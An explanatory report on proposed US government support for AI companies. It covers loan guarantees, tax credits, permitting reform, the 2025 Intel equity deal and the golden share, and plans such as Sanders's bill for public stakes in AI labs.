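On November 18, Warren sent Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. She asked what help they planned to give AI companies, whether officials had met any of the companies about a backstop, and whether anyone had prepared plans for an "explicit or implicit" one. She wanted written answers by December 1. Sacks had not replied by January 28, 2026, when she wrote to Altman. Warren gave OpenAI until February 13 to say whether it stood by Lehane's letter, how much guarantees would reduce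 its debt costs, and whether it would share any gains from federal support with taxpayers.

Warren's first letter overstates what OpenAI had requested, though her second is more precise. The first letter says the company wanted guarantees or grants for its own data centers, but Lehane had requested them for manufacturers and the power grid.

Warren also tries to estimate how much help OpenAI might need. The company had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, which she finds exceeds its forecast revenue by up to $300 billion. The estimate is rough, because she counts revenue only from 2028, leaving out $90 billion that OpenAI expected in 2026 and 2027, but ignores salaries and every other cost outside the commitments.

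### Chip factories, data centers and the tax credit

Altman's distinction between chip factories and data centers has some merit. A guarantee on a factory's debt helps OpenAI only indirectly, through more plentiful or cheaper chips, because the factory can sell to many customers and could keep selling to the others if OpenAI failed. A data center built for OpenAI has one tenant, and its owner may be unable to repay its loans if OpenAI stops paying rent.

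A promise to refuse guarantees for "OpenAI datacenters" covers less than it seems to, because other companies borrow the money to build many of them. Warren cites a Financial Times estimate that OpenAI's partners, including Oracle and CoreWeave, had borrowed almost $100 billion to build for it. With a government guarantee on those loans, taxpayers could have to repay them if OpenAI failed, even though OpenAI is not the borrower. The same would be true of guaranteed loans for a factory that made chips mainly for OpenAI.

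Warren also noted that Altman had turned down guarantees for OpenAI but had not rejected support for the whole industry, from which OpenAI would gain more than most companies.

The tax credit attracted less attention than the backstop but could have been worth more. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) put the credit at 35%. If all the spending qualified, the credit on $100 billion of data centers would be $35 billion, or nearly nine years of the interest savings in the earlier example. Lehane expected more than $400 billion of investment in OpenAI's Stargate data centers over three years, and 35% of $400 billion is $140 billion. The actual amount would depend on whether the credit covered the chips. Warren asked about this, and the answer is unclear from Lehane's letter.

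A tax credit costs the Treasury the full amount even if every data center succeeds, whereas a guarantee might cost nothing. Companies that owe no tax can take the existing credit as a cash payment, so it can also help firms that are losing money. Altman's statement about guarantees did not withdraw the request for a tax credit.

### Lockheed in 1971 and Chrysler in 1979

Congress has twice used loan guarantees to save a large manufacturer, and the government made money both times. One was Lockheed, which had lost money on a military transport plane and was developing a passenger jet, the TriStar. Rolls-Royce, which was making the jet's engines, went bankrupt in February 1971. The British government took over Rolls-Royce but would not pay to finish the engine unless it was assured that Lockheed would survive. Congress authorized guarantees on up to $250 million of bank loans, by 192 votes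 to 189 in the House and 49 to 48 in the Senate.

A board of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ran the program. Lockheed could not pay dividends while the guaranteed loans were outstanding, and the board could demand new managers if bad management had caused the trouble. Lockheed borrowed up to $245 million and no longer needed the guarantee by 1977. The government took fees instead of warrants and collected roughly $30 million.

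The TriStar lost Lockheed about $2.5 billion before production ended in the 1980s. Lockheed survived because it also had a large defense business. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable second business, so repayment of guaranteed loans for their data centers would depend much more on a single product.

The board was also a limited check on Lockheed's conduct, because a guarantor mainly watches whether the loan will be repaid. In 1975 the company admitted paying at least $22 million to foreign officials and political organizations since 1970, a period that included most of the guarantee's term. SEC and Senate investigators uncovered the payments, not the board's financial monitoring.

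Chrysler got a larger guarantee on stricter terms. In December 1979 Congress authorized up to $1.5 billion, on condition that the carmaker raise about $2 billion in concessions and new money from its workers, banks, dealers, suppliers and state governments. Unionized workers alone had to give up $462.5 million, and some creditors later accepted 30 cents on the dollar. The government took a first claim on Chrysler's assets, and a federal board had to be satisfied that the company could survive before it released each installment. Officials could therefore refuse at each stage, whereas they would have lost most of their bargaining power after signing a single guarantee for the whole amount.

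Chrysler borrowed $1.2 billion and repaid it in August 1983, seven years early. The government held warrants to buy 14.4 million Chrysler shares at $13 each. After the share price rose, Chrysler asked the Treasury to give up the warrants. The Treasury auctioned them instead, and Chrysler bought them back for $311 million. Warrants are one answer to Warren's question about sharing gains, but the government has to negotiate them before the company recovers.

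It is harder to say whether the $311 million from the warrants was enough for the risk. Chrysler had the guaranteed loans for about three years. At the 5% yearly default risk and 60% loss used earlier, taxpayers would have expected to lose around $110 million, so the warrants more than covered the expected loss. But Chrysler was close to bankruptcy, and its real risk was probably much higher. At 20% a year, the expected loss would have been about $430 million, more than the warrants brought in, so the government may have underpriced the guarantee even though it ended in a profit.

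Solyndra, a solar panel maker, may be a closer match for an AI data center. In 2009 the Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan for its new factory. The price of rival panels then collapsed. In early 2011, to try to keep the company alive, the department agreed that investors who put in another $75 million would be repaid before taxpayers. Solyndra went bankrupt that September, and taxpayers recovered almost nothing. Like a data center full of AI chips, the factory was specialized and lost most of its value when competing technology got cheaper. Lockheed and Chrysler, by contrast, had products, plants and customers that would have been worth something to a buyer.

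### Support that critics call a hidden bailout

After the 2025 dispute, the federal government did not guarantee any lab's data centers, but it did ease permitting, as Sacks had promised. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, changes how the federal government approves power lines, pipelines, power plants and other large projects. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) describes the main legal changes. Opponents have 150 days to challenge an environmental review in court, down from six years, and can sue only if they commented during the agency's public consultation. A court that finds a flaw can send the review back for correction but can no longer cancel the project's approval.

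Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call the act a covert bailout, in Block's sense of help that hides its purpose and beneficiaries. They concede that the act does not explicitly charge taxpayers for a rescue, but argue that it protects AI development from market discipline and that the industry wanted it in place before Democrats took over Congress in January. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) uses the phrase "backdoor bailout" and objects that the act overrides the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities have over the industry.

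The act does contain much of what OpenAI had requested. Lehane wanted faster environmental reviews, broader standing permits under the Clean Water Act and a stronger federal power to approve transmission lines. BAAJA doubles the length of those permits to ten years, and the sponsors' summary, *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver* (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee), lists the transmission power among the act's main provisions. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) reports that versions of permitting reform had stalled in Congress for decades and that renewable energy companies, fossil fuel companies and labor unions all supported this one. Most environmental groups opposed it.

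In the sponsors' announcement, *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, Senator Martin Heinrich says the act will make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they require. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers, $35 billion more than under current policy. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, reports that the estimate covers ten years and that states could use the money to lower other customers' rates. *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits*, a memo to congressional staff by Cha and Kircher (2026), argues that households would gain little or nothing. Much of the act's effect depends on rules that federal regulators have yet to write. Even the full $35 billion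 would cost the industry only $3.5 billion a year, about 0.5% of what the five largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) argues that the act has some benefit for data centers but is not an unqualified gift to them. It also reports that within hours of the bill's release, opponents were planning to link it to data centers, which 71% of Americans would not want near their homes. Their message was therefore partly tactical, though it could still be right.

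The act helps data centers mainly through electricity, which Blum calls the biggest obstacle to getting AI infrastructure running. A company that has borrowed $10 billion at 9% pays $900 million in interest for every year that a finished data center waits for power. Lenders may also charge less once a court can no longer cancel the approval for a power line the project needs, because that lowers the probability of default in the formula for a guarantee's cost. A guarantee leaves that probability unchanged and moves the lender's loss to taxpayers, which BAAJA does not do. The burden of faster approvals falls on people who live near the projects, who have lost some of their power to stop them.

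On this evidence, BAAJA benefits the industry but is not a bailout. It applies to healthy and failing companies alike, and it would not help a lab that could not pay its next cloud bill. It could make a later rescue more likely if cheaper and faster construction leads companies to build more data centers than they can fill.

Some other favors on Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's list come closer to a hidden bailout. In August 2026 the SEC exempted some data center bonds from important rules, which they say makes risky AI debt easier to package and sell throughout the financial system. The exemption lowers borrowing costs, as a guarantee would, but leaves the risk with whoever buys the bonds. If those buyers include pension funds and insurers, a future government would find it harder to let the borrowers fail. On November 12, as investors were selling AI shares, the White House urged agencies to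 limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. The administration described this as updating old rules. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer say it protects AI developers from paying for damage their models cause. If so, the victims of a hack would bear part of the cost.

AI Now's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* also lists government purchases of AI and help with sales to foreign countries as federal support. If an agency signed a large contract mainly to keep a struggling lab in business, that would be a bailout, and outsiders would have trouble telling it from an ordinary purchase.

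Covert support also gets the public less in return. Chrysler had to disclose its finances, win concessions from its creditors and give the government warrants before it received any guaranteed credit. An AI company that benefits from a faster permit or a liability limit owes the government nothing for it, and officials learn nothing new about its finances or its models.

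## The 2025 Intel deal and what government shares can control

The public can get something back for its help by taking shares. An ordinary share entitles its holder to part of any dividend, and the holder can sell it for more if the company does well. It also carries a vote, which shareholders use to elect directors and approve major decisions such as mergers. The directors hire and fire the chief executive.

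Companies can separate voting rights from profits. Non-voting shares can still earn dividends, and Anthropic has two special kinds of share that carry only votes. If a company pays $5 billion in dividends, the owner of 10% of its shares collects $500 million whether or not it votes. But 10% of the votes is rarely enough to elect one director. A government that only wants its money back therefore doesn't need votes, but one that wants to change how a lab behaves needs votes, a veto or some power that doesn't come from shares.

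In August 2025 the US Commerce Department agreed to take a 9.9% stake in Intel. The company had lost $19 billion in 2024 and fallen behind Taiwan's TSMC in manufacturing, but it could still pay its debts, so the deal was not a bailout. It is the most detailed recent example of the US government becoming a minority shareholder in a large technology company.

### What the government paid

The terms are in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice that listed US companies must file after a major event. The government agreed to pay Intel $8.87 billion for 433.3 million new shares, or $20.47 each. About $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of a grant that Intel had won under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. The other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military and intelligence agencies.

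Intel issued 274.6 million of the shares on August 27, when the grant money arrived. It put the other 158.7 million in escrow, where a third party holds them until the government pays out the Secure Enclave money. If the government never pays some of that money, for whatever reason, it still gets half of the remaining escrowed shares for free. If it had paid none of the money, it would have received 79.4 million shares, worth nearly $2 billion at the time.

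Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on August 22, the day of the agreement, so the government got a discount:

($24.80 − $20.47) × 433.3 million shares = about $1.9 billion

The 9.9% figure is a percentage of the shares that existed before the deal. With the new shares included in the total, the government's stake is about 9%.

Intel announced an "$8.9 billion investment" by the government, while President Trump boasted that the United States had paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion. Which description is fairer depends on whether Intel would have received the money anyway. If it would have received all of it, Intel gave away $10.7 billion of shares. If it would have received none, it sold new shares at a $1.9 billion discount. If it would have received half, the deal cost its other shareholders about $6.3 billion. These figures exclude the value of the grant conditions that the government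 dropped.

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder suing to cancel the deal, agrees with Trump on this point. In *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, Paisner (2026) argues that Intel had already earned the money or had a right to it. In December 2024, Intel's finance chief called the grant agreement "ironclad". When the deal closed, Intel also certified that it had spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible work, roughly the size of the whole grant.

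But the money was less certain than Paisner suggests. The government paid the grant in stages as Intel reached construction milestones. By the end of June 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion and asked for another $850 million it had earned, so most of the remainder depended on future milestones. In July its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, slowed construction in Ohio, which made those milestones harder to reach. The administration had also hinted that it might withhold grants. If that threat was unlawful, though, it is a poor reason to put a lower value on Intel's claim.

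### Votes, a warrant and the conditions that disappeared

The government received ordinary voting shares in Intel but must vote them as Intel's board recommends. Notebookcheck reported that the government would have no seat on the board. Before the deal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the shares would be non-voting and that the government had no intention of meddling in Intel's business, according to Fortune (2025).

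Despite this promise, the government may vote as it likes on any proposal that would breach the agreement, make it hard for Intel to keep to it, or "materially and adversely impact" Intel's relationship with the US government. The last exception could cover a lot, because the government has a lot of influence over what harms its own relationship with a company.

On most matters, however, the promise strengthens the directors. If every shareholder votes and the government always votes its 9% with the board, opponents need about 55% of the remaining votes to win, instead of 50%. Paisner complains that the directors could have issued non-voting shares but instead took these votes for themselves. The government's stake therefore makes Intel's managers harder to replace, even if they perform badly.

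The government also received a five-year warrant to buy up to 240.5 million more shares, about 5% of the company, at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for Intel and other companies. The warrant is meant to make selling the factories expensive. At the August 2025 share price, a sale would have given the government a gain of about $1.2 billion at the other shareholders' expense.

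That penalty grows with the share price and disappears below $20. Intel would be most tempted to sell its factories if it were in serious trouble. Its shares would probably be cheap then, so the warrant could be worth little just when the government needed it. The warrant also covers only ownership, so Intel could close a factory without triggering it as long as it kept 51% of the business.

In return for the shares, the government gave up conditions that had constrained Intel more directly. Intel's second *Form 8-K* (2025), which covers the deal's closing, lists them. Intel no longer had to reach milestones before receiving the money, follow the grant's workforce policies, or share cash with the government if a factory project earned more than a set amount.

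Some limits remain. Intel can't spend the grant on dividends, share buybacks or facilities abroad. It also can't expand chipmaking in certain countries, do joint research with certain foreign entities, or sell itself to a prohibited buyer. If it breaks these rules, the government may be able to demand some or all of the money back.

The swap gave the government a claim on the whole company's profits instead of a possible share of the cash from particular factories. It also left the government with much less power over what Intel builds than it had as a grant-maker. Under the grants, officials could withhold the next payment if a factory missed its milestones, much as the Chrysler board could refuse to release the next installment of guaranteed credit. After August 27, the only grant money left to withhold was the Secure Enclave payments.

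### Pressure on Intel before the deal

The government's strongest influence on Intel came before it owned any shares. On August 7, 2025, after Senator Tom Cotton had questioned Tan's investments in Chinese companies, Trump wrote that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Urges Intel CEO to Step Down, Calling Him ‘Conflicted’* (2025) notes that he gave no evidence. Tan went to the White House on August 11. CTech reported that Trump questioned him about plans to turn Intel around, and that Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were the only cabinet members present.

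Trump later said he had asked Tan for 10% of the company. Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025) quotes him as saying that Tan had arrived "wanting to keep his job" and that the United States had ended up $10 billion richer.

*‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarizes WIRED's report on internal Intel records that came out through Paisner's lawsuit. According to the records, David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, then warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said Trump expected to announce a deal on Friday. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said a refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also urged Intel to think about how the administration's goodwill could help it, for instance in winning customers. According to the board's minutes, the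 proposed terms "were not, in their current form, attractive to the company". The directors approved the deal two days later.

Paisner calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Both accounts may be partly true, because the board got something for its shares but was bargaining with an administration that controlled Intel's grants and had just demanded the removal of its chief executive. Paisner adds that Intel's law firm, Skadden, had earlier agreed to do $100 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported.

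The episode suggests that an agreement to hold shares passively limits only what a government does as a shareholder. It does not stop a president from publicly attacking a chief executive or officials from delaying a grant, and it was these powers that swayed Intel. In November 2026 Trump said he had persuaded Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, again without claiming to have used a shareholder's vote. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute argues that companies under such pressure start basing decisions on political need instead of what is good for the business, according to 凤凰网's *不要以为这是谈判”，美媒曝光特朗普政府入股英特尔内幕* (2026).

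Owning shares may still give officials more reason to use those other powers. A government that holds 9% of Intel gains when Intel wins customers. Fortune reported that some analysts wondered before the deal whether a government stake might lead companies to order more Intel chips to please the president.

### Whether the government could legally take the shares

Paisner's main legal argument is that only Congress can let the government become part-owner of a listed company. According to the complaint, the CHIPS Act provides for grants and loan guarantees but does not mention shares. In 2008, Congress explicitly allowed the Treasury to take shares and warrants in banks, which suggests that it gives this permission explicitly when it intends to.

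The government's best answer is probably a clause in the CHIPS legislation that lets the commerce secretary make grants, contracts and "other transactions" on terms the secretary thinks appropriate. Those terms could include taking shares in return for a grant. But Intel had already signed a grant agreement without that term, and it is harder to argue that the secretary could add it afterwards. A new grant that required shares from the start would be easier to defend.

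Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or the executive branch might find all or part of the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". It also warned that the Commerce Department could change the terms on its own to comply with future federal laws, and that no other part of the government had promised to support the deal.

The case is a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf because its directors won't. Paisner has to show that asking the directors first would have been pointless, and argues that it would have been because they feared the president and had gained from the voting promise. Paisner filed the suit in Delaware's Court of Chancery in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department then moved it to federal court. The docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al*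 (2026) shows that on May 21 Intel's directors and the Commerce Department asked the judge to dismiss the case. Stan reports that a hearing is due on December 10.

Paisner wants the court to cancel the government's shares and the warrant, and to make the directors pay damages. The judge could dismiss the case without deciding whether the CHIPS Act allows share purchases, for example by ruling that Paisner should have gone to the board first. The law would then remain unsettled, and few others could bring a case. Taxpayers generally can't sue over how the government spends money, and a company that has just agreed to a deal with the administration has little reason to challenge it in court.

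### Intel since the deal

The government has made a large profit on paper. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values the government's 433.3 million Intel shares at about $61 billion at their record close on June 22, 2026, and about $24 billion on November 6. The lower figure is still 2.7 times what the government paid.

The government could not have sold at the peak, because the agreement bars it from selling any of its shares for a year after closing, until late August 2026. After that, it can sell only through offerings to many investors at once, which stops it from selling the whole stake to one of Intel's rivals. It cannot sell the escrowed shares until it has paid for them. Within two weeks of the deal, Intel (2025) registered the shares and the warrant for possible resale, but this was a formality that the agreement required.

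Because Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, the government can collect its profit only by selling shares. The higher share price has also made the warrant a stronger deterrent to Intel giving up majority ownership of its foundry. If Intel did so at the early November price of about $55, the warrant would give the government a gain of roughly $8.5 billion.

Intel's business has improved too. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.5 billion and a net profit of $3.3 billion. Revenue from data centers and AI rose 78% from a year earlier to $7.3 billion, and foundry revenue, which includes work for other parts of Intel, rose 58% to $6.7 billion. By May, Apple and Tesla were showing interest in having Intel make chips for them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intel CEO Who Won Over Trump and Musk Now Needs a Breakthrough*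 (2026).

But the recovery is fragile. Intel forecast lower revenue for the fourth quarter, and its shares fell as much as 30% the next day. Despite the profitable third quarter, Intel had a net loss of $11.4 billion for the first nine months of the year, according to Europa Press' *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026).

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the government's stake. Demand for AI hardware grew enormously over the same period and would have helped Intel in any case. The $5.7 billion in cash made Intel's finances safer, but Intel might have received most of it anyway. Customers may have wanted to please the president, or may have needed another supplier when chips were scarce. The government's profit shows that it bought at a good time, but is weak evidence about whether it can pick companies well.

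### U.S. Steel and MP Materials

Two other deals from the summer of 2025 gave the government different rights. Fortune (2025) mentions both as forerunners of the Intel stake. In June the government took a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for about $14 billion. The government paid nothing for the share, which gives it no claim on profits. It could demand the share because it can block foreign takeovers on security grounds.

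Under the golden share, U.S. Steel needs President Trump's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, move production or jobs abroad, or cut the roughly $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest by 2028. The share also limits closures of American plants and lets the government choose one director. After Trump leaves office, the Treasury and Commerce departments take over the veto.

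The administration used this power within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the 800 or so workers. Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the golden share to prevent this, and U.S. Steel dropped the plan. The golden share has no economic value, but it let the government block a decision that it could not have blocked with a 9% stake and a promise to vote with the board. The intervention may also have kept an uneconomic operation going at the company's expense, a cost that doesn't appear in any public budget.

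The Pentagon used money and a purchase contract at MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States. In July 2025 it agreed to buy $400 million of the company's preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary shares if the company fails. If the Pentagon converted them into ordinary shares and exercised a warrant it also received, it would own about 15% of the company.

The price floor may matter more than the shares. For ten years, the Pentagon guarantees MP at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, a material used in powerful magnets. If the market price is $70 and MP produces 5,000 tonnes in a year, the Pentagon owes MP $40 on each of 5 million kilograms, or $200 million. Two such years would cost as much as the shares. If the price rises above $110, the government eventually receives 30% of the excess. The Pentagon also promised that all the magnets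 from MP's planned factory will have buyers for ten years.

The price floor protects MP from Chinese producers, who dominate the market and can push prices below an American mine's operating costs. Like a loan guarantee, it shifts risk to taxpayers, but it covers falling prices instead of default. It also makes the government's shares more valuable, since MP's profits depend partly on the government's payments.

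### Which terms would work for an AI lab

A government could fairly easily copy the profit side of the Intel deal. Shares and warrants work the same way in any company, and a sale restriction like Intel's would stop a later administration from selling the whole stake to one rival lab. The difficulty would be the price. At Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, a 9.9% stake would cost almost $150 billion, about 17 times what the government paid Intel. A stake in a lab in distress would be far cheaper, but the shares might prove worthless.

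The financing of the Intel deal would be harder to repeat. The government paid with money that Intel was already expecting, and no frontier lab is publicly known to have a comparable unpaid grant. Congress would probably have to approve new spending, and it could also state clearly that the government may own shares, which would end the legal doubt behind Paisner's lawsuit. Without new funding, officials would have to use other kinds of pressure, such as contracts and permits, to get shares without paying for them. Some of the 2026 proposals for public stakes in AI companies would use legislation instead.

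If the government bought shares in a lab to check its conduct, promising to vote with the board would make little sense. At Anthropic, the government would be voting with directors who already answer largely to the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the promise would reassure investors and foreign customers who feared political control. Intel, which made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, warned that having the government as a large shareholder could hurt its foreign business. A lab that sells access to its models worldwide would face the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because its customers send it their private data.

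The Intel warrant could be adapted to punish a lab for selling its model weights or moving its main operations abroad, since a court can tell whether either has happened. A breach of safety practice would be a much worse trigger, because the lab and the government could argue for years about whether one had occurred. Like Intel's, the warrant would also be worth least when the share price is low. Setting the purchase price near zero would fix this, since the government would then gain from using the warrant as long as the shares had any value.

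The golden share would give the government the most control for the least money of any right in these deals. It would work best for rare, visible decisions, such as a merger, a foreign sale or the transfer of a whole data center. U.S. Steel can't close a plant secretly, but a lab can start training a model or change its safeguards without anyone outside knowing, so a veto over those decisions would be useless unless officials could see what the lab was doing. A veto can also only stop things, such as the release of a model. It could not make the lab hire more safety researchers or test the model properly.

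The MP Materials price floor would work worst for an AI lab. A kilogram of neodymium-praseodymium will be the same product in ten years, whereas the price of a given level of AI performance falls quickly as models improve. With a floor set for today's models, the government would soon be paying a lab for services that nobody wanted at that price. It could avoid this with a long contract to buy whatever the lab's best model is at the time, but it would then be supporting the lab as a customer and could attach conditions without owning shares.

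## Proposals for public shares in AI companies

Under the plans for AI labs that came out between April and July 2026, the government would pay nothing for its shares, unlike its Intel shares, which it bought with grant money. The companies would donate the shares or hand them over as a tax. Only Senator Bernie Sanders has worked out most of the details of his plan.

| Plan | Who gives up shares | How many | Who holds them | Who votes them | Who gains |
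|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (April) | Not stated | Not stated | A public fund | Not stated | All citizens |
| Trump's remarks (June) | AI companies that agree to | Not stated | Undecided | Not stated | "The American public" |
| Sanders's bill (June) | Companies with AI sales above $200 million a year | 50% | A Treasury trust fund | A seven-member commission | The public, through payments and services |
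| OpenAI's reported offer (July) | OpenAI, and other labs if they join | 5% | Probably a public fund | Undecided | American households |

### Trump's remarks and OpenAI's offer

On June 5, 2026, President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). He called the idea "a partnership in this revolution", according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported that Trump was discussing voluntary stakes, though he also said that he and Bernie Sanders "aren't that far apart" on the economics.

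The White House did not say how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with the shares, according to Fortune (2026). Officials also differed on who should get them. Lutnick favored a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. Bessent preferred to use the shares to fund Trump Accounts, investment accounts for Americans under 18.

In an April policy paper, OpenAI had also proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and in the many other firms that adopt AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). The paper left governments and companies to work out where the money would come from. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the paper's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

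Altman has separately suggested taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If a company paid in new shares every year and the fund kept them all, the fund would own about 22% of the company after ten years and half after 27.

In July the Financial Times reported a more specific offer, in which OpenAI would give the government 5% of the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) describes the stake as a donation and bases its value on the company's March valuation of $852 billion. Altman wanted every leading American lab to give the same fraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The shares would go into a fund modeled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

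Nobody had settled who would vote the shares. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business and controls it, so giving a new shareholder votes might require changing the Foundation's rights. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were "very preliminary", and Axios expected a deal to need an act of Congress (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Investors told Axios that the offer was a PR stunt or a bid for political favor. At the time, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models.

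### Sanders's 50% stake

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18. The bill would impose a one-time tax on each large AI company, paid in newly issued shares, that would give the Treasury half of the company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the government. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake would fall to 13%.

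The government would get half of every class of share. At Anthropic, that appears to include the special voting shares that give the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their power.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for serious failings. The commission would elect as many directors to each company's board as its votes allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at shareholders' expense.

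Half the votes can block any measure that needs a majority, and would usually be enough to pass one, because many small shareholders never vote. Sanders wants this power as much as the money, and told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI developments, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

The bill covers far more than the frontier labs. The $200 million threshold is about a day and a half of OpenAI's revenue, and the tax also applies to makers of AI chips, owners of AI data centers and advanced robotics companies. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. Alphabet would therefore have to part with Google DeepMind. DeepMind could then no longer rely on advertising profits to cover its losses, so the bill would add to the number of labs that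 could go bankrupt.

It would also make new money harder to raise, because a company would owe the fund one free share for every share it issued to an investor or employee. Suppose the fund owns half of a lab worth $100 billion, and the lab raises $20 billion by selling new shares. The lab is then worth $120 billion, so the fund's half rises from $50 billion to $60 billion. The new investors want $20 billion of shares for their $20 billion, which leaves the older private shareholders with $40 billion instead of $50 billion. Those shareholders would have good reason to put off selling new shares until the lab was desperate for money.

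The payments to the public may be the weakest part of the plan. Senator Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that distributing 5% of the fund each year would provide more than $1,000 per person. But under the bill, these payments must not require selling shares, and Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. If OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion, 5% of the fund's half is about $31 billion a year. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend on their half, so OpenAI would have to pay out more than $62 billion a year. Its annualized revenue is about $50 billion, and it is losing money.

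### Anthropic's position and the lack of a deal

Anthropic has supported sharing AI's gains but has not publicly offered its own shares. Tech Times described the company in June as "sitting it out". Axios reported that Anthropic had argued for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people investments before AI disrupts their jobs, with priority for those in the most exposed occupations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in a June essay quoted by Roll Call that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. He also mentioned capital accounts as an option.

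Sanders counts Anthropic among the supporters of a sovereign wealth fund. His bill quotes the company as saying that such a fund could "shape the sector's behavior" and spread wealth more fairly. That statement supports the general idea but does not commit Anthropic to a 5% donation, let alone a 50% tax. A donation has become harder since Anthropic's shares started trading in November, because it would shrink outside shareholders' stakes, and they could sue the directors who approved it.

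By early December 2026, there was no public sign that any lab had agreed to hand over shares or that Congress had passed a law requiring it. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), published in late August, describes the Sanders bill as a proposal and notes that the White House had released no details of its own plans as of July. Sanders had no cosponsors when he announced the bill. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so he would have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will control both houses. If it passed, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service.

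### What 5% and 50% would be worth

Unlike a rescue, these plans would bring the companies no new money. If OpenAI donated a 5% stake, its cash would not change, and its existing shareholders would own slightly less of the company. The plans also depend on the shares being valuable, whereas a government usually considers a rescue when a company's shares are nearly worthless.

The figures below start from the $1.25 trillion valuation in OpenAI's unfinished funding round, which is partly a hope until the round closes.

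| Total value of OpenAI's shares | 5% stake | 50% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 trillion (latest valuation sought) | $62.5 billion | $625 billion |
| $375 billion (after a 70% fall) | $18.75 billion | $187.5 billion |
| Usually nothing (in bankruptcy) | $0 | $0 |

The 5% stake comes to about $180 for each of roughly 340 million Americans now and $55 after the fall. Getting even that much in cash would be difficult because OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, and a large government sale would push down the price of the remaining shares.

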